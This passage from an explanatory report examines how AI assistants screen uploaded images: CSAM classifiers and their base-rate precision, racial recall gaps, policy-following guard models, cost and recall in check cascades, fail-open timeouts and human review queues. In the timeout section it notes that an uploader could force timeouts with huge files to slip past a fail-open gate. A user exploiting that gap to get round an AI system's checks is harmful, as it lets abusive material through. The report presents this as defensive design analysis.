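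OpenAI got around the shortage of lawful examples by working with NCMEC, and so could train and evaluate the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases. The card also covers the removal of repeated images (deduplication). Without this step, copies of one photo could end up in both the training set and the test set. The test would then partly measure how well the classifier recognises images it was trained on, and a hash list can already recognise known images.

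Besides its main score, the classifier gives a separate signal for whether suspected CSAM may be AI-generated. OpenAI says no other widely available classifier does this, Newsroom America reports. The signal can help reviewers decide what to look at first, presumably because a new photograph may show a child who is still in danger. But it could be risky to give an image low priority because it seems AI-generated, since an offender can use AI to alter a photo of a real child.

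OpenAI tested the classifier both offline, on a held-out set of images, and online, on real uploads. ROOST notes that the card explains why precision can look very different in the two settings. The main reason is probably the base rate, as this formula shows:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a classifier flags 0.1% of harmless images (its false positive rate) and 80% of harmful ones (its recall). These figures are invented, but they would be respectable for a real classifier.

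| Share of images that are abusive | Precision |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 (a balanced test set) | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.8% |

The classifier is the same in every row. On the balanced test set, a reviewer would hardly ever see a false alarm, but when only 1 in 100,000 images is harmful, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Recall doesn't depend on the base rate, so an offline test can measure it as long as the test images resemble the ones people upload.

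### Half the flags, the same number of finds

The first section's estimate of 48% fewer flags for about as many abusive images found comes from the online evaluation. According to AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026), a summary of the announcement, the images came from ChatGPT. The result is unusually relevant to an input gate because the test used an assistant's own traffic.

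Precision is the share of flagged images that are abusive. The new tool finds as many abusive images as the old one with 52% as many flags, so its precision is 1/0.52 ≈ 1.9 times as high. For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 were abusive, its precision was 20%. The new tool would flag 520 images to find 200, a precision of 38%.

The same figures limit how high the old tool's precision can have been. The abusive images it found must be among those the new classifier flagged, so T can't be much more than 0.52N. Therefore, at most about 52% of the old tool's flags on this traffic were correct.

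Neither calculation involves the images that both tools missed. Each tool's recall would be 80% if the traffic in the example contained 250 abusive images and 10% if it contained 2,000, but the number of flags and the precision would be the same in both cases.

The missing number is hard to estimate. Reviewers could inspect a random sample of the images that neither tool flagged, but at a base rate of 1 in 100,000, they would have to look at a million private uploads to find at most about ten abusive images.

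A cheaper method estimates the total number of abusive images from the overlap between what two tools find, much as ecologists estimate a fish population by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. Suppose each tool finds 200 abusive images and 150 of them are the same. The second tool has then found 75% of the first tool's images. If it finds the same share of all abusive images, the total is 200 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 267, of which the two tools together found 250. That assumption probably doesn't hold, because both tools are likely to find the obvious images and miss the same difficult ones. The true total would then be higher, so the estimate is closer to a minimum.

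The comparison also shows a sensible way to choose between versions of a classifier, which is to compare their precision when they find roughly the same number of abusive images. Otherwise, a version that flags fewer images will almost always look more precise, even if it misses more of the abusive ones.

### What the early partners measured

Three companies tried the classifier before its release, and their results appear inconsistent. Reviewers at fal, which hosts AI models that make images and video, confirmed the 72% mentioned earlier. Newsroom America reports that one in four flagged cases led to a ban at invideo AI, which makes a video generator.

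These two figures measure different things. The fal figure covers only high scores, where precision should be best. The invideo AI figure counts bans, and a company may choose not to ban someone even when a flag was partly justified. The two services may also have different base rates, which alone could produce a gap of this size. An operator that installs the classifier shouldn't expect either number on its own traffic.

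SafetyKit's 90% recall on drawings and animations is encouraging, because a classifier trained mainly on photographs could easily fail on them. But the figure depends on which of these images SafetyKit already knew about. If the company had found them with another classifier, the test set would lack the ones that classifiers tend to miss.

OpenAI acknowledges several weaknesses in the classifier. ROOST reports that it does worse on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI hasn't tested it on video. An operator whose assistant accepts video could run the classifier on single frames, but the published figures don't measure how well that works. OpenAI also warns that a score alone can't establish that an image shows abuse, and it gives access only to organisations that can review what the classifier flags and report it to NCMEC.

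### Which children it misses

OpenAI broke its offline results down by estimated age, race and sex. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups that OpenAI reported.

Out of 1,000 abuse images in each group, the classifier would miss 387 of those tagged as Black and between 97 and 155 in each of the other groups. An abuse image of a Black child would be 2.5 to 4 times as likely to get through.

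Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that, if the test set is true to life, abuse of Black children could more often go undetected. They give OpenAI credit for publishing the figure but expect it to investigate the cause and show improvement. They also point out that no other developer publishes such figures, so it's impossible to know whether competing classifiers do better. Given the racial disparities that researchers have found in text moderation and other image filters, they think similar gaps are likely elsewhere. (One of the authors, Camille François, works at ROOST, which built OpenAI's classifier into its own free review software. That may explain some of the article's warmth, but it hardly weakens the criticism.)

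The gap between 61.3% and 84.5% is unlikely to be due to chance unless the groups were very small. Even with only 100 images in each group, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 percentage points, and the gap is 23. A more serious possibility is that the groups differ in other ways. If the images tagged as Black were on average darker or more compressed, or showed younger children, those features would explain part of the gap. That would affect how to fix it, but the gap would remain in practice if real uploads differ in the same way.

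The labels are crude because, as Rodriguez and colleagues note, US racial categories don't measure physical appearance. Children with the same skin tone may have different tags, and one tag covers a wide range of skin tones. The 61.3% is therefore an average, and the results could be much worse for some children. Labels for skin tone and lighting would give engineers a better idea of what to change. The categories may also not suit other countries, and Rodriguez and colleagues expect classifiers trained on Britain's police database of abuse images to perform differently.

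Rodriguez and colleagues argue that publishing such gaps tends to shrink them, as it did in other areas of image recognition. An operator can act sooner by adding a second classifier trained on different data, which helps to the extent that the two miss different images. Lowering the threshold would also catch more images in every group, but it would produce more false positives.

### Rules written in plain language

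The law largely settles what a CSAM classifier should look for, but each operator writes its own rules on violence, hate symbols and adult pornography, and may change them. A classifier with fixed categories is hard to adapt to these differing rules. If its training examples group surgery and street fights under "gore", an operator that wants to allow surgery but not street fights has to find new examples and retrain it.

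*SAFEVISION* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard model that reads each image together with the operator's written definitions of the forbidden categories. It answers with either a category alone, which is faster, or a category and an explanation. To add a category, the operator adds its definition to the text, with a few worked examples in words if necessary.

SafeVision starts from InternVL2.5, a small open vision-language model, in versions with about 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on a set they call VisionHarm-T, which they built as follows:

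1. They ran a classifier over LAION-400M, a collection of images from the web, to find ones that might be harmful.
2. They gave four vision-language models the definition of a category and asked whether each image belonged to it. They kept only images for which all four answered yes.
3. They generated six different questions and answers about each image, because training on a single repeated question made the model worse at understanding pictures and at following the policy.

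SafeVision was then trained in rounds. After each round, GPT-4o, a general model that OpenAI released in 2024, analysed the mistakes and revised the policy if an image fitted no existing definition. The models then voted again on which images belonged in the set, and SafeVision's vote gained weight with each round.

A language model normally writes a category name in several pieces, called tokens, and each one takes time. Xu and colleagues made every category name a single token, which cut the model's time per image by 18% and raised accuracy by 1.3%.

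SafeVision's developers tested it on part of VisionHarm-T and on VisionHarm-C, a second set that they collected and labelled by hand. VisionHarm-C has 2,863 images in 15 categories, and about three-quarters of them are AI-generated.

| Test | SafeVision's accuracy | Lead over GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VisionHarm-T | 92.0% | 8.6% |
| VisionHarm-C | 91.3% | 15.5% |

The result on VisionHarm-T may be inflated. Requiring four models to agree removes the borderline images, which are the hard ones. One of the four, the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2.5, is also a starting point for SafeVision, so the labels are not fully independent of the model being tested. If the later rounds of voting also changed the test images, SafeVision itself helped determine its own test set.

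VisionHarm-C is more convincing because people labelled it. It also includes categories, such as identity cards, that have no counterpart among the ten in VisionHarm-T. If the researchers trained only on VisionHarm-T, the 91.3% result partly shows how well the model applies definitions that weren't in its training. A stricter test would report results for the unfamiliar categories separately. It would also include policies that contradict the training, such as one that allows blood but forbids alcohol, because a model that had only memorised what harmful pictures look like would fail on them.

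Accuracy is also a poor guide to how a gate would perform. In the first section's example, where 1% of images violate the rule, a check that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate. An operator would need to know the false positive rate, because nearly all uploads are harmless.

Speed is the stronger part of the case for SafeVision. Xu and colleagues give the time per image as about 300 milliseconds in one place and under 100 in another, and either would be fast enough for an AI assistant. They also report that SafeVision is more than 16 times faster than GPT-4o. If SafeVision takes 300 milliseconds, GPT-4o would take about five seconds, a delay that users would notice on every picture.

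General models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, and a current one might well be more accurate than SafeVision on both tests. But a large model still costs more to run on every upload than a small one, so an operator might save it for the doubtful cases. However, Xu and colleagues found that small vision-language models without special training often did worse as guards than traditional classifiers.

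A written policy would suit an assistant well. VisionHarm-T counts disasters and political images among its categories, and VisionHarm-C counts alcohol and identity cards. A social network for teenagers might want to restrict some of these, but an assistant that helps people fill in forms has to accept identity cards, so its operator could leave that category out. For the man with the cut hand, the operator could write that accidental wounds are allowed and torture is not. A rule that wounds are allowed when the user wants medical advice would not work, because SafeVision classifies the image without the user's question. Such a rule needs a guard model that takes both as input.

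### The same classifier on different pictures

People choose what they post on a social network with an audience in mind, but they send an assistant whatever they need help with, such as a screenshot of an error message, a scanned lease or a photo of a mole that has changed colour. A classifier that an operator borrows from a platform may have been trained on few such pictures.

The change in the mix of pictures can sharply reduce the classifier's precision, even if it handles each kind of picture as well as before. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.01% of everyday pictures and 5% of harmless medical close-ups, because bare skin resembles what it learned to look for. Suppose also that on both services, 10 in every million uploads are abusive and the classifier catches 8 of them.

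| | Platform | Assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical close-ups among harmless uploads | 0.1% | 3% |
| False positives per million uploads | 150 | 1,600 |
| Precision | 5% | 0.5% |

The figures are invented, but the effect they illustrate is general. A kind of picture that classifiers often misjudge does little harm on a platform where it is rare, but it can account for most of the errors on an assistant if people send it more often there. Those errors also affect the people who have the best reason to send such pictures.

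Recall can also change, because a classifier usually shrinks an image before scoring it. An abusive photo that fills the whole upload may be easy to recognise, but the same photo as a thumbnail in a screenshot of a chat may lose too much detail. Hive's classifier accepts nothing smaller than 100 × 100 pixels, but a minimum size for the whole file doesn't help if the photo occupies only one corner of it. An operator could cut large screenshots into pieces and score each one, but that takes more computing time, and every extra piece is another chance of a false positive.

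Before letting a classifier block anything, an operator can run it silently on its own traffic for a few weeks and have reviewers check the images it flags. This shows the precision the operator will get in practice and which harmless pictures the classifier wrongly flags. For pornography or gore, the operator can then add those pictures to the training set if its privacy terms allow.

A small operator can check the images its classifier flags and report any CSAM it finds, but it can't build a collection of abusive images to measure recall, so it has to rely on tests by organisations that are legally allowed to hold the material. ROOST has begun research, led by Rebecca Portnoff, into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools, and OpenAI calls for a shared, independent benchmark in its model card. A benchmark useful for AI assistants would have to include abusive photos inside screenshots, and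 its harmless images would have to include rashes, X-rays and scanned forms as well as holiday photos.

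## How are cheap and expensive checks chained together?

An operator can chain checks in a cascade, where a check that needs little compute screens every image and passes only the suspicious ones to a large model.

The classic example comes from face detection. Software must examine about 50,000 overlapping windows in one photo, of which at most a few dozen contain a face. *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes a detector that chains 38 checks together. A good first check almost never misses a face and, with very little computation, rejects about half of the windows without one. The detector rejects most windows so early that, on average, it runs fewer than two of the 38 checks per window. Violating uploads are also rare, so an operator can save money in the same way.

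### What a cascade saves and what it loses

Suppose a service receives N images. The first check runs on all of them, and the second runs only on the share that the first passes on. Adding up the two bills and dividing by N gives:

cost per image = cost of first check + share passed on × cost of second check

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two cascades that Anthropic built to stop people from using Claude to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Both check text, but the same arithmetic applies to images. In the first cascade, a cheap check screened every conversation and sent about 10% of them to a check that cost three times as much. The cascade therefore cost 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 times as much as the cheap check alone, compared with 3 times as much for running the expensive check on everything. The cheap check accounted for 1 ÷ 1.3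 = 77% of the cascade's cost, which matches the share reported in the paper.

A stricter filter would have saved little more, because the cost can't fall below the 1 that the cheap check costs. Anthropic instead replaced the cheap check with a probe, a tiny classifier that reads the numbers the guarded model computes anyway as it works. The probe costs almost nothing and passed on 5.5% of traffic, so the formula gives 0.055 × 3 = 0.165, about an eighth of 1.3. The paper reports an eightfold saving. (A probe isn't available to everyone. As *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for running language models, points out, an application that uses another company's model through an API has no access to those internal numbers.)

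The price of a cascade is recall. Suppose users send 1,000 violating images, and the first check passes on 95% of them. The second check receives 950 and flags 90% of those, or 855. In general:

total recall = recall of first check × recall of second check on what it receives

Total recall here is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. Of the 145 missed images, the first check discarded 50 and the second cleared 95. A better second check could reduce the 95 but not the 50, because it never runs on those 50. Even a perfect second check would leave total recall at 95%.

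The first check should have a loose threshold, because its false positives use some computing time but don't lead to a refusal unless the second check agrees. Cunningham and colleagues set their first threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of examples from Anthropic's own attack tests. When they ran the version with a probe as the first check on a month of real traffic, the whole system flagged only 0.05% of queries for refusal. The second check thus cleared about 99% of what the probe had passed on.

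For both factors, the formula uses the second check's rate on the images it receives, which can differ from its rate on ordinary pictures. The violating images that the first check passes on tend to be the more obvious ones, so the second check may catch a larger share of them than of violating images in general. The harmless images that the first check passes on are the deceptive ones, so the second check will make more false positives on them than on ordinary pictures. Viola and Jones observed this in their later checks. An operator should therefore test the second check on images that the first has passed on.

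A chain's overall pass rate is the product of its checks' pass rates, so it falls as checks are added. *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (2004), a later paper by Viola and Jones, gives the example of ten checks that each keep 99% of the faces they receive and wrongly pass 30% of the windows without a face. Together, the ten checks keep about 90% of the faces and pass about 6 in a million of the other windows.

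A first check can also flag the clearest violations without a second check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives Google's probe two thresholds for spotting prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The system accepts a prompt that scores below the lower threshold, flags one above the upper threshold, and sends anything in between to a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash produced fewer errors than using Flash on everything, although the error bars are wide. The paper also reports beating Flash at about 2% of its cost, but by the cost formula, sending 8% of prompts to Flash should cost at least about 8% as much as sending them all. The two figures may describe different settings, or the prompts sent to Flash may be much shorter than average, since some of the test prompts ran to about 900,000 tokens.

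### TikTok's router and ranker

*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), from TikTok, is the most detailed public account of a cascade for visual content. The cascade is designed for platforms where people upload hundreds of millions of videos a day. It has a cheap check, called a router, and an expensive one, called a ranker.

The router keeps a bank of example videos, called seeds, that represent high-risk content. It converts each new upload into an embedding and passes the video on if the embedding is close enough to that of a seed. This is like matching against a hash list, except that the router looks for similar content rather than copies of one picture. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how TikTok used 430 million videos, 230 million of them with detailed labels, to train the model to place videos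 with the same kind of risk close together even when they look different. Software finds some seeds by looking for dense clusters of similar videos, and moderators choose others by hand. Adding seeds doesn't require retraining, so TikTok can respond to a new trend within a day, whereas updating a classifier takes five days on average.

The ranker is a vision-language model built around Mistral-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. TikTok fine-tuned it on 300,000 examples, split equally among general questions about pictures, descriptions of videos, and moderation decisions. TikTok asks the ranker whether each video breaks a rule, and the ranker has to answer "yes" or "no" in a single token. To choose that token, the model first computes a raw score for every possible token. TikTok puts the raw scores for "yes" and "no" through the softmax function from the previous section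 to get a score between 0 and 1. TikTok can then choose how high the score must be before the system acts, which the answer alone wouldn't allow because it would be "yes" at both 0.51 and 0.99.

| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Traffic the router filtered out | 97.5% |
| Compute, compared with running the ranker on everything | 1.5% |
| Change in moderation actions, live test on 12 issues | +41.27% |
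| Change in precision of the whole system, live test | +19.16% |
| Ranker's best F1 on a test set | 61.29 |
| Older classifier's best F1 on the same test set | 36.81 |

F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when both precision and recall are high. "Best" F1 is the highest F1 at any threshold. The base model without TikTok's fine-tuning reached only 31.32, lower than the older classifier's score. Xu and colleagues found the same problem with small models that judge images.

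The traffic and compute figures don't match. If the router filters out 97.5% of videos, the ranker still runs on 2.5%. By the compute formula, the cascade should then use 2.5% of the compute of full deployment, plus whatever the router uses. To reach 1.5%, the videos passed on would have to take at most 60% as much compute as the average video, perhaps because they are shorter. Wang and colleagues don't explain the gap, but it hardly affects the case for the cascade, which saves more than 97% of the compute by either figure.

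The live results imply a larger gain together than separately. If the system took 41% more actions and each was 19% more likely to be correct, it took about 1.41 × 1.19 = 1.68 times as many correct actions. This assumes that both figures cover the same actions and that the 19% is a relative increase. If it means percentage points, the gain is larger. On comparable traffic, more correct actions mean higher recall, so the new system probably finds considerably more violating videos than the old one.

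The number of violating videos the system still misses is unknown, because Wang and colleagues drew their 50,000 test videos from the router's output. That sample is appropriate for measuring the ranker, but it excludes everything the router discarded. Suppose the ranker catches 70% of the violating videos it receives. Total recall would be 66.5% if the router sends it 95% of violations and 35% if the router sends it half, but the F1 scores would be the same. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the router could miss violations.

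Liang and colleagues measured recall on three trends that they checked by hand, each with 120 to 225 videos. Retrieval from seeds found more than 95% of the videos in each trend, while the existing classifier found less than 3%. This is strong evidence that seeds help with new trends, but TikTok already knew about these three, and the paper doesn't explain how the team established the total number of videos in each. The router could still miss a harmful video that resembles no seed. An operator of an AI assistant could use a seed bank to react quickly to a new kind of abuse, but relying on it as the only first check would be risky.

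### Checks that can only reject

In 2024, Yelp, a website for reviews of local businesses, described a smaller system for the videos that customers attach to their reviews. The system first compares each upload with similarity hashes of videos Yelp has removed before, and automatically discards matches. The rest go to a neural network, which scores a sample of frames and combines the results. If a score exceeds its threshold, Yelp hides the video until a human reviewer removes or restores it.

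Yelp's first check works in the opposite direction from TikTok's router. The router can clear a video for good, whereas the hash check can only reject one. A violating video that the hash check misses still goes to the neural network, so the miss isn't final. The recall of these two checks together is:

recall = recall of first check + (1 − recall of first check) × recall of second check on the rest

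If hash matching finds 30% of violating videos and the network catches 80% of the others, the pair catches 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 86%. Even a hash check that found nothing would leave the network's 80% intact. (Sampling frames does lose something for good, because a violation that appears only in a skipped frame gets no score.)

An input gate can combine the two designs. Hash matching runs first and can refuse an upload but never clear it, so its weakness with cropped copies matters much less, because any it misses still go to the next check. A loose classifier then clears most of the remaining images, and a more capable model checks the few that look suspicious.

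### Choosing the expensive check

For that last step, an operator could use a general model that reasons from a written policy. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of freely available models that do this for text. They can't read images, but their other limits probably apply to similar models that can.

One limit is accuracy. OpenAI has found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard reasoning directly from the policy, and suggests training such a classifier for more complex risks. In one of OpenAI's tests, models had to apply several policies to each text and scored a point only if they got all of them right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did so for 46.3% of texts, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode for 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI uses internally, for 52.2%.

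Reasoning also takes too much time and compute to run on everything, so OpenAI runs a cascade, using smaller, faster classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner assesses. Sometimes Safety Reasoner works in the background so that the user doesn't have to wait, and OpenAI can still step in if it finds something unsafe.

A trained classifier is likely to be faster and more accurate than a reasoning model when the rule is stable and has plenty of lawful examples, such as a ban on pornography. A reasoning model is more useful when the rule is new or has exceptions that depend on the request.

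### Before, during and after the answer

Every check in an input gate can delay the reply. In the timings from earlier sections, PDQ hashing takes about 0.08 seconds, SafeVision up to 0.3 seconds and GPT-4o about 5 seconds. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from different hardware.

If every image goes through the first two checks, every user waits about 0.4 seconds. If 5% of images then go to a model as slow as GPT-4o, the average delay rises to about 0.6 seconds, but the people who sent those images wait more than 5 seconds. The average is therefore useful for estimating the operator's bill but not for judging what users experience. Most of the people with long waits will have sent harmless pictures that look suspicious, such as the man with the cut hand.

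The operator can hide some of the delay by running checks while the model works. According to its *Quickstart*, OpenAI's Guardrails software can run checks before the call to the model, in parallel with it, or on the output. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends making the model wait for a check when starting the model would be too costly or risky, and running the two in parallel when speed matters more. Parallel checks are the default in OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, but its documentation warns that the model may already have used tokens or run tools before a check flags a problem. Stopping the answer at that point would not recall an email that a tool had already sent.

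For a plain chat, the operator can start the model immediately and hold back its first word until the checks have finished. If the model takes one second to produce that word, 0.4 seconds of checks add no delay, and a check that takes 5.4 seconds adds 4.4 seconds. The operator wastes compute only on answers to the few images it refuses.

| When | Checks that fit | What a flag can still prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
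| Before the model receives the image | Hash matching, fast CSAM classifier | Any processing by the model |
| While the model works, before its first word appears | Other image classifiers, guard model that reads image and request together | The whole answer |
| While the answer appears | Checks on the text or picture the model produces | The rest of the answer |
| After the answer | Slow reasoning models, human review, audits | Only later misuse, through a warning, a ban or a report |

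Hash matching can run before anything else, but choosing which uploads go to the guard model takes more care. If an image classifier selects them, an ordinary portrait of a colleague will never reach the guard model, because nothing in the portrait looks suspicious. The cascade would then miss nearly all requests to undress someone, however good the guard model was. For images that become harmful only in combination with a request, the check that selects uploads for the guard model has to cover the request too.

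Checks on the answer can catch some of what earlier checks missed. Anthropic's probe keeps scoring a conversation as Claude writes, and can escalate it at any point. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode in which Amazon's service scans each piece of an answer before releasing it. This delays every piece slightly, and developers who don't want that delay can use an asynchronous mode.

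### When a check doesn't finish

Any check can crash or take too long, so the operator has to decide in advance whether the model should still answer when that happens. Engineers call answering anyway "failing open" and refusing "failing closed".

Major providers' checks often fail open. If the content filter in Microsoft's Azure AI service is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the developer can tell only by checking the response for an error message. OpenAI's Guardrails software also continues by default when a check fails to run, though developers can switch on a strict mode that raises an error instead. But for sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI advises developers to fail closed if a review times out.

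Suppose a service gets a million images a day, 10 of them violating, and the first check times out on 0.1% of all images. Refusing the unchecked images turns away about 1,000 people a day. Answering anyway, known as failing open, lets through an average of one violating image every 100 days. Failing open looks reasonable here, especially if the operator repeats the check afterwards.

Refusing images after a timeout is easier to justify at the second check. If the first check sends on 5% of all images, including 95% of the violating ones, the second receives about 50,000 images, and a 0.1% timeout rate affects only 50 of them. Refusing those 50 stops almost as many violating images as refusing the 1,000 that time out at the first check. An operator could therefore sensibly answer when the first check times out and refuse when the second does.

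This reasoning assumes that timeouts happen at random. In a full outage of the first check, all 10 violating images a day would get through. An uploader who discovers that huge files cause timeouts could get past the gate at will, so the operator should limit file sizes and watch for sudden jumps in the timeout rate. Known CSAM should also be treated more strictly. Hash matching is so fast that the gate can try again, and refuse the image if the second attempt fails. Since a timeout is no evidence against the user, the message should ask them to try again later, and the refusal shouldn't count towards a penalty.

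### Auditing what the first check discards

TikTok could have estimated how many videos its router missed by running the ranker on a random sample of those the router discarded. Any operator with a cascade can do the same. Human reviewers then need to look only at what the expensive check flags, which costs less than having them inspect random uploads and intrudes on fewer people's privacy. The audit can run after the AI model has answered the user, so it adds no delay.

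With TikTok's figures, auditing 1% of the discarded videos would increase the ranker's work by about 39%, because the ranker would process nearly 1% of all traffic in addition to the existing 2.5%.

If the operator audits one discarded image in ten, each violation it finds stands for about ten that the first check missed. Therefore:

recall of first check ≈ violations the cascade found ÷ (violations the cascade found + audit finds ÷ share audited)

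In the earlier example, the cascade found 855 violating images. If an audit of 10% of the images the first check discarded turns up 4 more, that suggests about 40 were missed in total, so the first check's estimated recall is 855 ÷ (855 + 40) = 96%. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 4 finds. The first check could plausibly have discarded anywhere from about 11 to about 102 violations that the expensive check would recognise, which puts its recall between 89% and 99%.

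As with the overlap method in the previous section, the true recall is probably somewhat lower, because the two checks tend to miss the same images. But the audit does measure how many violations the operator missed by using a cascade instead of running the expensive check on every image.

An operator can find more missed violations for the same money by auditing discarded images just below the threshold more often than the rest. It might check one in 10 of the images near the threshold and one in 1,000 of the others, then count each violation found as 10 or 1,000 missed violations, respectively. The estimate is correct on average as long as every discarded image has some chance of being selected, but it can vary widely from sample to sample. Three violations found near the threshold and one elsewhere would give 30 + 1,000 = 1,030, nearly all of it from a single image. With a result like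 that, the operator has reason to sample more low-scoring images before changing the threshold.

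## What can human reviewers do when the answer is due in seconds?

A person who opened the photo of the cut hand and read the question beside it would see at once that the man wants medical help. Platforms send hard cases to people for this reason. But with an AI assistant, a reviewer almost always sees the case after the model has answered. Reviewers can still confirm reports, decide what happens to accounts, hear appeals and check whether the thresholds are set correctly.

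### Why review can't come before the answer

Suppose a reviewer needs one minute per image on average, and flagged images arrive at random times. For a single reviewer, the standard formula from queueing theory is:

average time to a decision = review time ÷ (1 − share of time the reviewer is busy)

If a review takes one minute, a reviewer who is busy half the time delivers a decision after 2 minutes on average. The average rises to 5 minutes for a reviewer who is busy 80% of the time, and to 20 minutes at 95%. Several reviewers sharing a queue can shorten the wait, but never to less than the one minute of review. To get close to that minute, the operator would have to pay reviewers to sit idle at all hours, in every language its users write in.

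The same work needs few people if it can wait. A service that receives a million images a day and flags 0.1% of them has 1,000 images to review, which takes about 17 hours, or a day's work for three people.

Operators have therefore left screening in the seconds before the answer to software. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers, themselves versions of Claude, that each check for one kind of harm while the main conversation continues. Human reviewers can still check first when the user expects to wait. Someone who publishes a customised assistant in a public store, for example, can tolerate a day's delay, so the operator can have it reviewed before release, as a platform could.

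### Which images people see, and in what order

A platform typically divides classifier scores into bands. Software acts alone on the highest scores and ignores the lowest, and people review the uncertain ones in between. For CSAM, however, OpenAI advises developers to have people review high-confidence or high-severity signals, which a platform would otherwise handle automatically. This is presumably because a high score may lead to a report to the authorities, which a person should check first.

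Within the queue, the order matters more than the total when there are too few reviewers. A simple way to rank posts on a platform is:

priority = chance of a violation × severity × expected further views

A post that is 90% likely to break a mild rule (severity 1) and will get 100 more views has a priority of 90 (0.9 × 1 × 100). A post that is 20% likely to break a rule five times as severe and will get 10,000 more views has a priority of 10,000 (0.2 × 5 × 10,000). A reviewer who worked through the queue by classifier score would open the lower-priority post first.

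This formula does not work for an assistant. A private upload has no further views, so every image would get a priority of zero. The best replacement for reach is the harm that could still happen. A photo that suggests a child is in danger today should be reviewed before an old image that has circulated for years, even if the classifier gives the old one a higher confidence score. OpenAI works roughly this way after a report. Where there is evidence that abuse is continuing, its staff investigate further and send NCMEC a supplementary report for priority handling.

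Reviewers also need someone senior to take hard cases to. OpenAI's guide for developers recommends a written playbook that sets out who reviews reports, how to escalate urgent ones, what action to take against the user and who may decide on that action. If a child is in immediate danger, the guide advises contacting the emergency services. A small company can find such a case on a Sunday, and it will handle it badly if nobody has decided in advance who may look at the file or call the police.

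Companies differ in how much of this they do by hand. *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026) says that people review everything flagged by the systems at Runway, which makes AI video generators. Runway reported 516 cases to NCMEC in 2025, about 1.4 a day. Even if only one flag in ten led to a report, people would have about 14 images a day to review. OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day, so reviewing every flag there would take a much larger staff. McDowell doesn't give the number of flags, which would measure the workload better.

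OpenAI makes human review a condition of access to its new classifier, and ROOST says other free tools for novel CSAM do the same. Companies without a safety team can use Coop, ROOST's free software, for review queues, enforcement rules, appeals and NCMEC reporting, but they still need to find reviewers.

### How reliable is a reviewer?

Most figures on classifiers are calculated as if the reviewers were always right. For example, fal's reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags from OpenAI's classifier, which would be the precision of those flags if the reviewers made no mistakes. Suppose they misjudged 5% of the abusive images and 5% of the harmless ones. If x is the true precision, then 0.95x + 0.05(1 − x) = 0.72, and x is about 74%. So modest reviewer errors hardly change that result.

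Reviewers' errors matter much more when most flags are false. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 images, of which 200 are abusive, and reviewers again misjudge 5% of the abusive images and 5% of the rest. The operator can act on one reviewer's decision or have a second reviewer check every image the first confirmed as abusive.

| | Abusive images confirmed | Harmless images confirmed | Share of confirmations that are wrong |
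| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer | 190 | 40 | 17% |
| Two reviewers who agree | About 180 | 2 | 1% |

A reviewer who is right 95% of the time is wrong about 17% of the images they confirm as abusive, because there were four harmless images for every abusive one. Requiring a second reviewer to agree removes nearly all of those mistakes. The two reviewers will disagree on about 48 images, roughly 10 of them abusive, and these disputed images should go to a specialist instead of being dropped.

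Real reviewers are unlikely to do quite so well, because the calculation assumes that they make their mistakes independently. Two reviewers will both struggle with a face that could be 17 or 19, and they will misread unclear guidelines in the same way. Meta's rule that two reviewers must agree didn't keep the Colombian cartoon out of its bank. Hiding the first reviewer's decision from the second helps a little, because it stops the second from copying the first.

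Public measurements of reviewer accuracy are scarce. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that Facebook's review teams made the wrong decision in more than one in ten cases, depending on the type of content. That figure is old and covers everything from spam to hate speech, so it is a poor guide to CSAM, where many images are unambiguous. But it suggests that the 5% in the example isn't too pessimistic for rules that need judgement.

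An operator can estimate how often its reviewers are wrong by giving a random sample of images to two of them separately. If each is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the sample. The operator can work backwards from the disagreement rate to estimate the error rate without knowing the right answers. This estimate is a minimum, because mistakes that both reviewers make don't show up as disagreements.

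Better instructions should reduce the shared mistakes. In WeProtect Global Alliance's *A vital new resource in the fight against child sexual abuse material*, Google explains that its free tools help companies decide which files to look at first but did not help with the manual review that follows. It has now added guidelines meant to make reviewers' decisions more consistent. However, a bad guideline can lead every reviewer to make the same mistake.

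Reviewers' mistakes can affect later cases because platforms use their decisions as training labels. If reviewers remove all photos of wounds, a classifier trained on their decisions will soon flag wounds with high confidence. The labels also come almost entirely from images that a classifier had already flagged, so they include its false alarms but very few of its misses. Random audits of unflagged images, like those in the previous section, fix this for lawful categories. For CSAM, most operators can't build a training set, but they can record the score and the reviewer's decision for each case and use those pairs to adjust the threshold.

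### What the work does to reviewers

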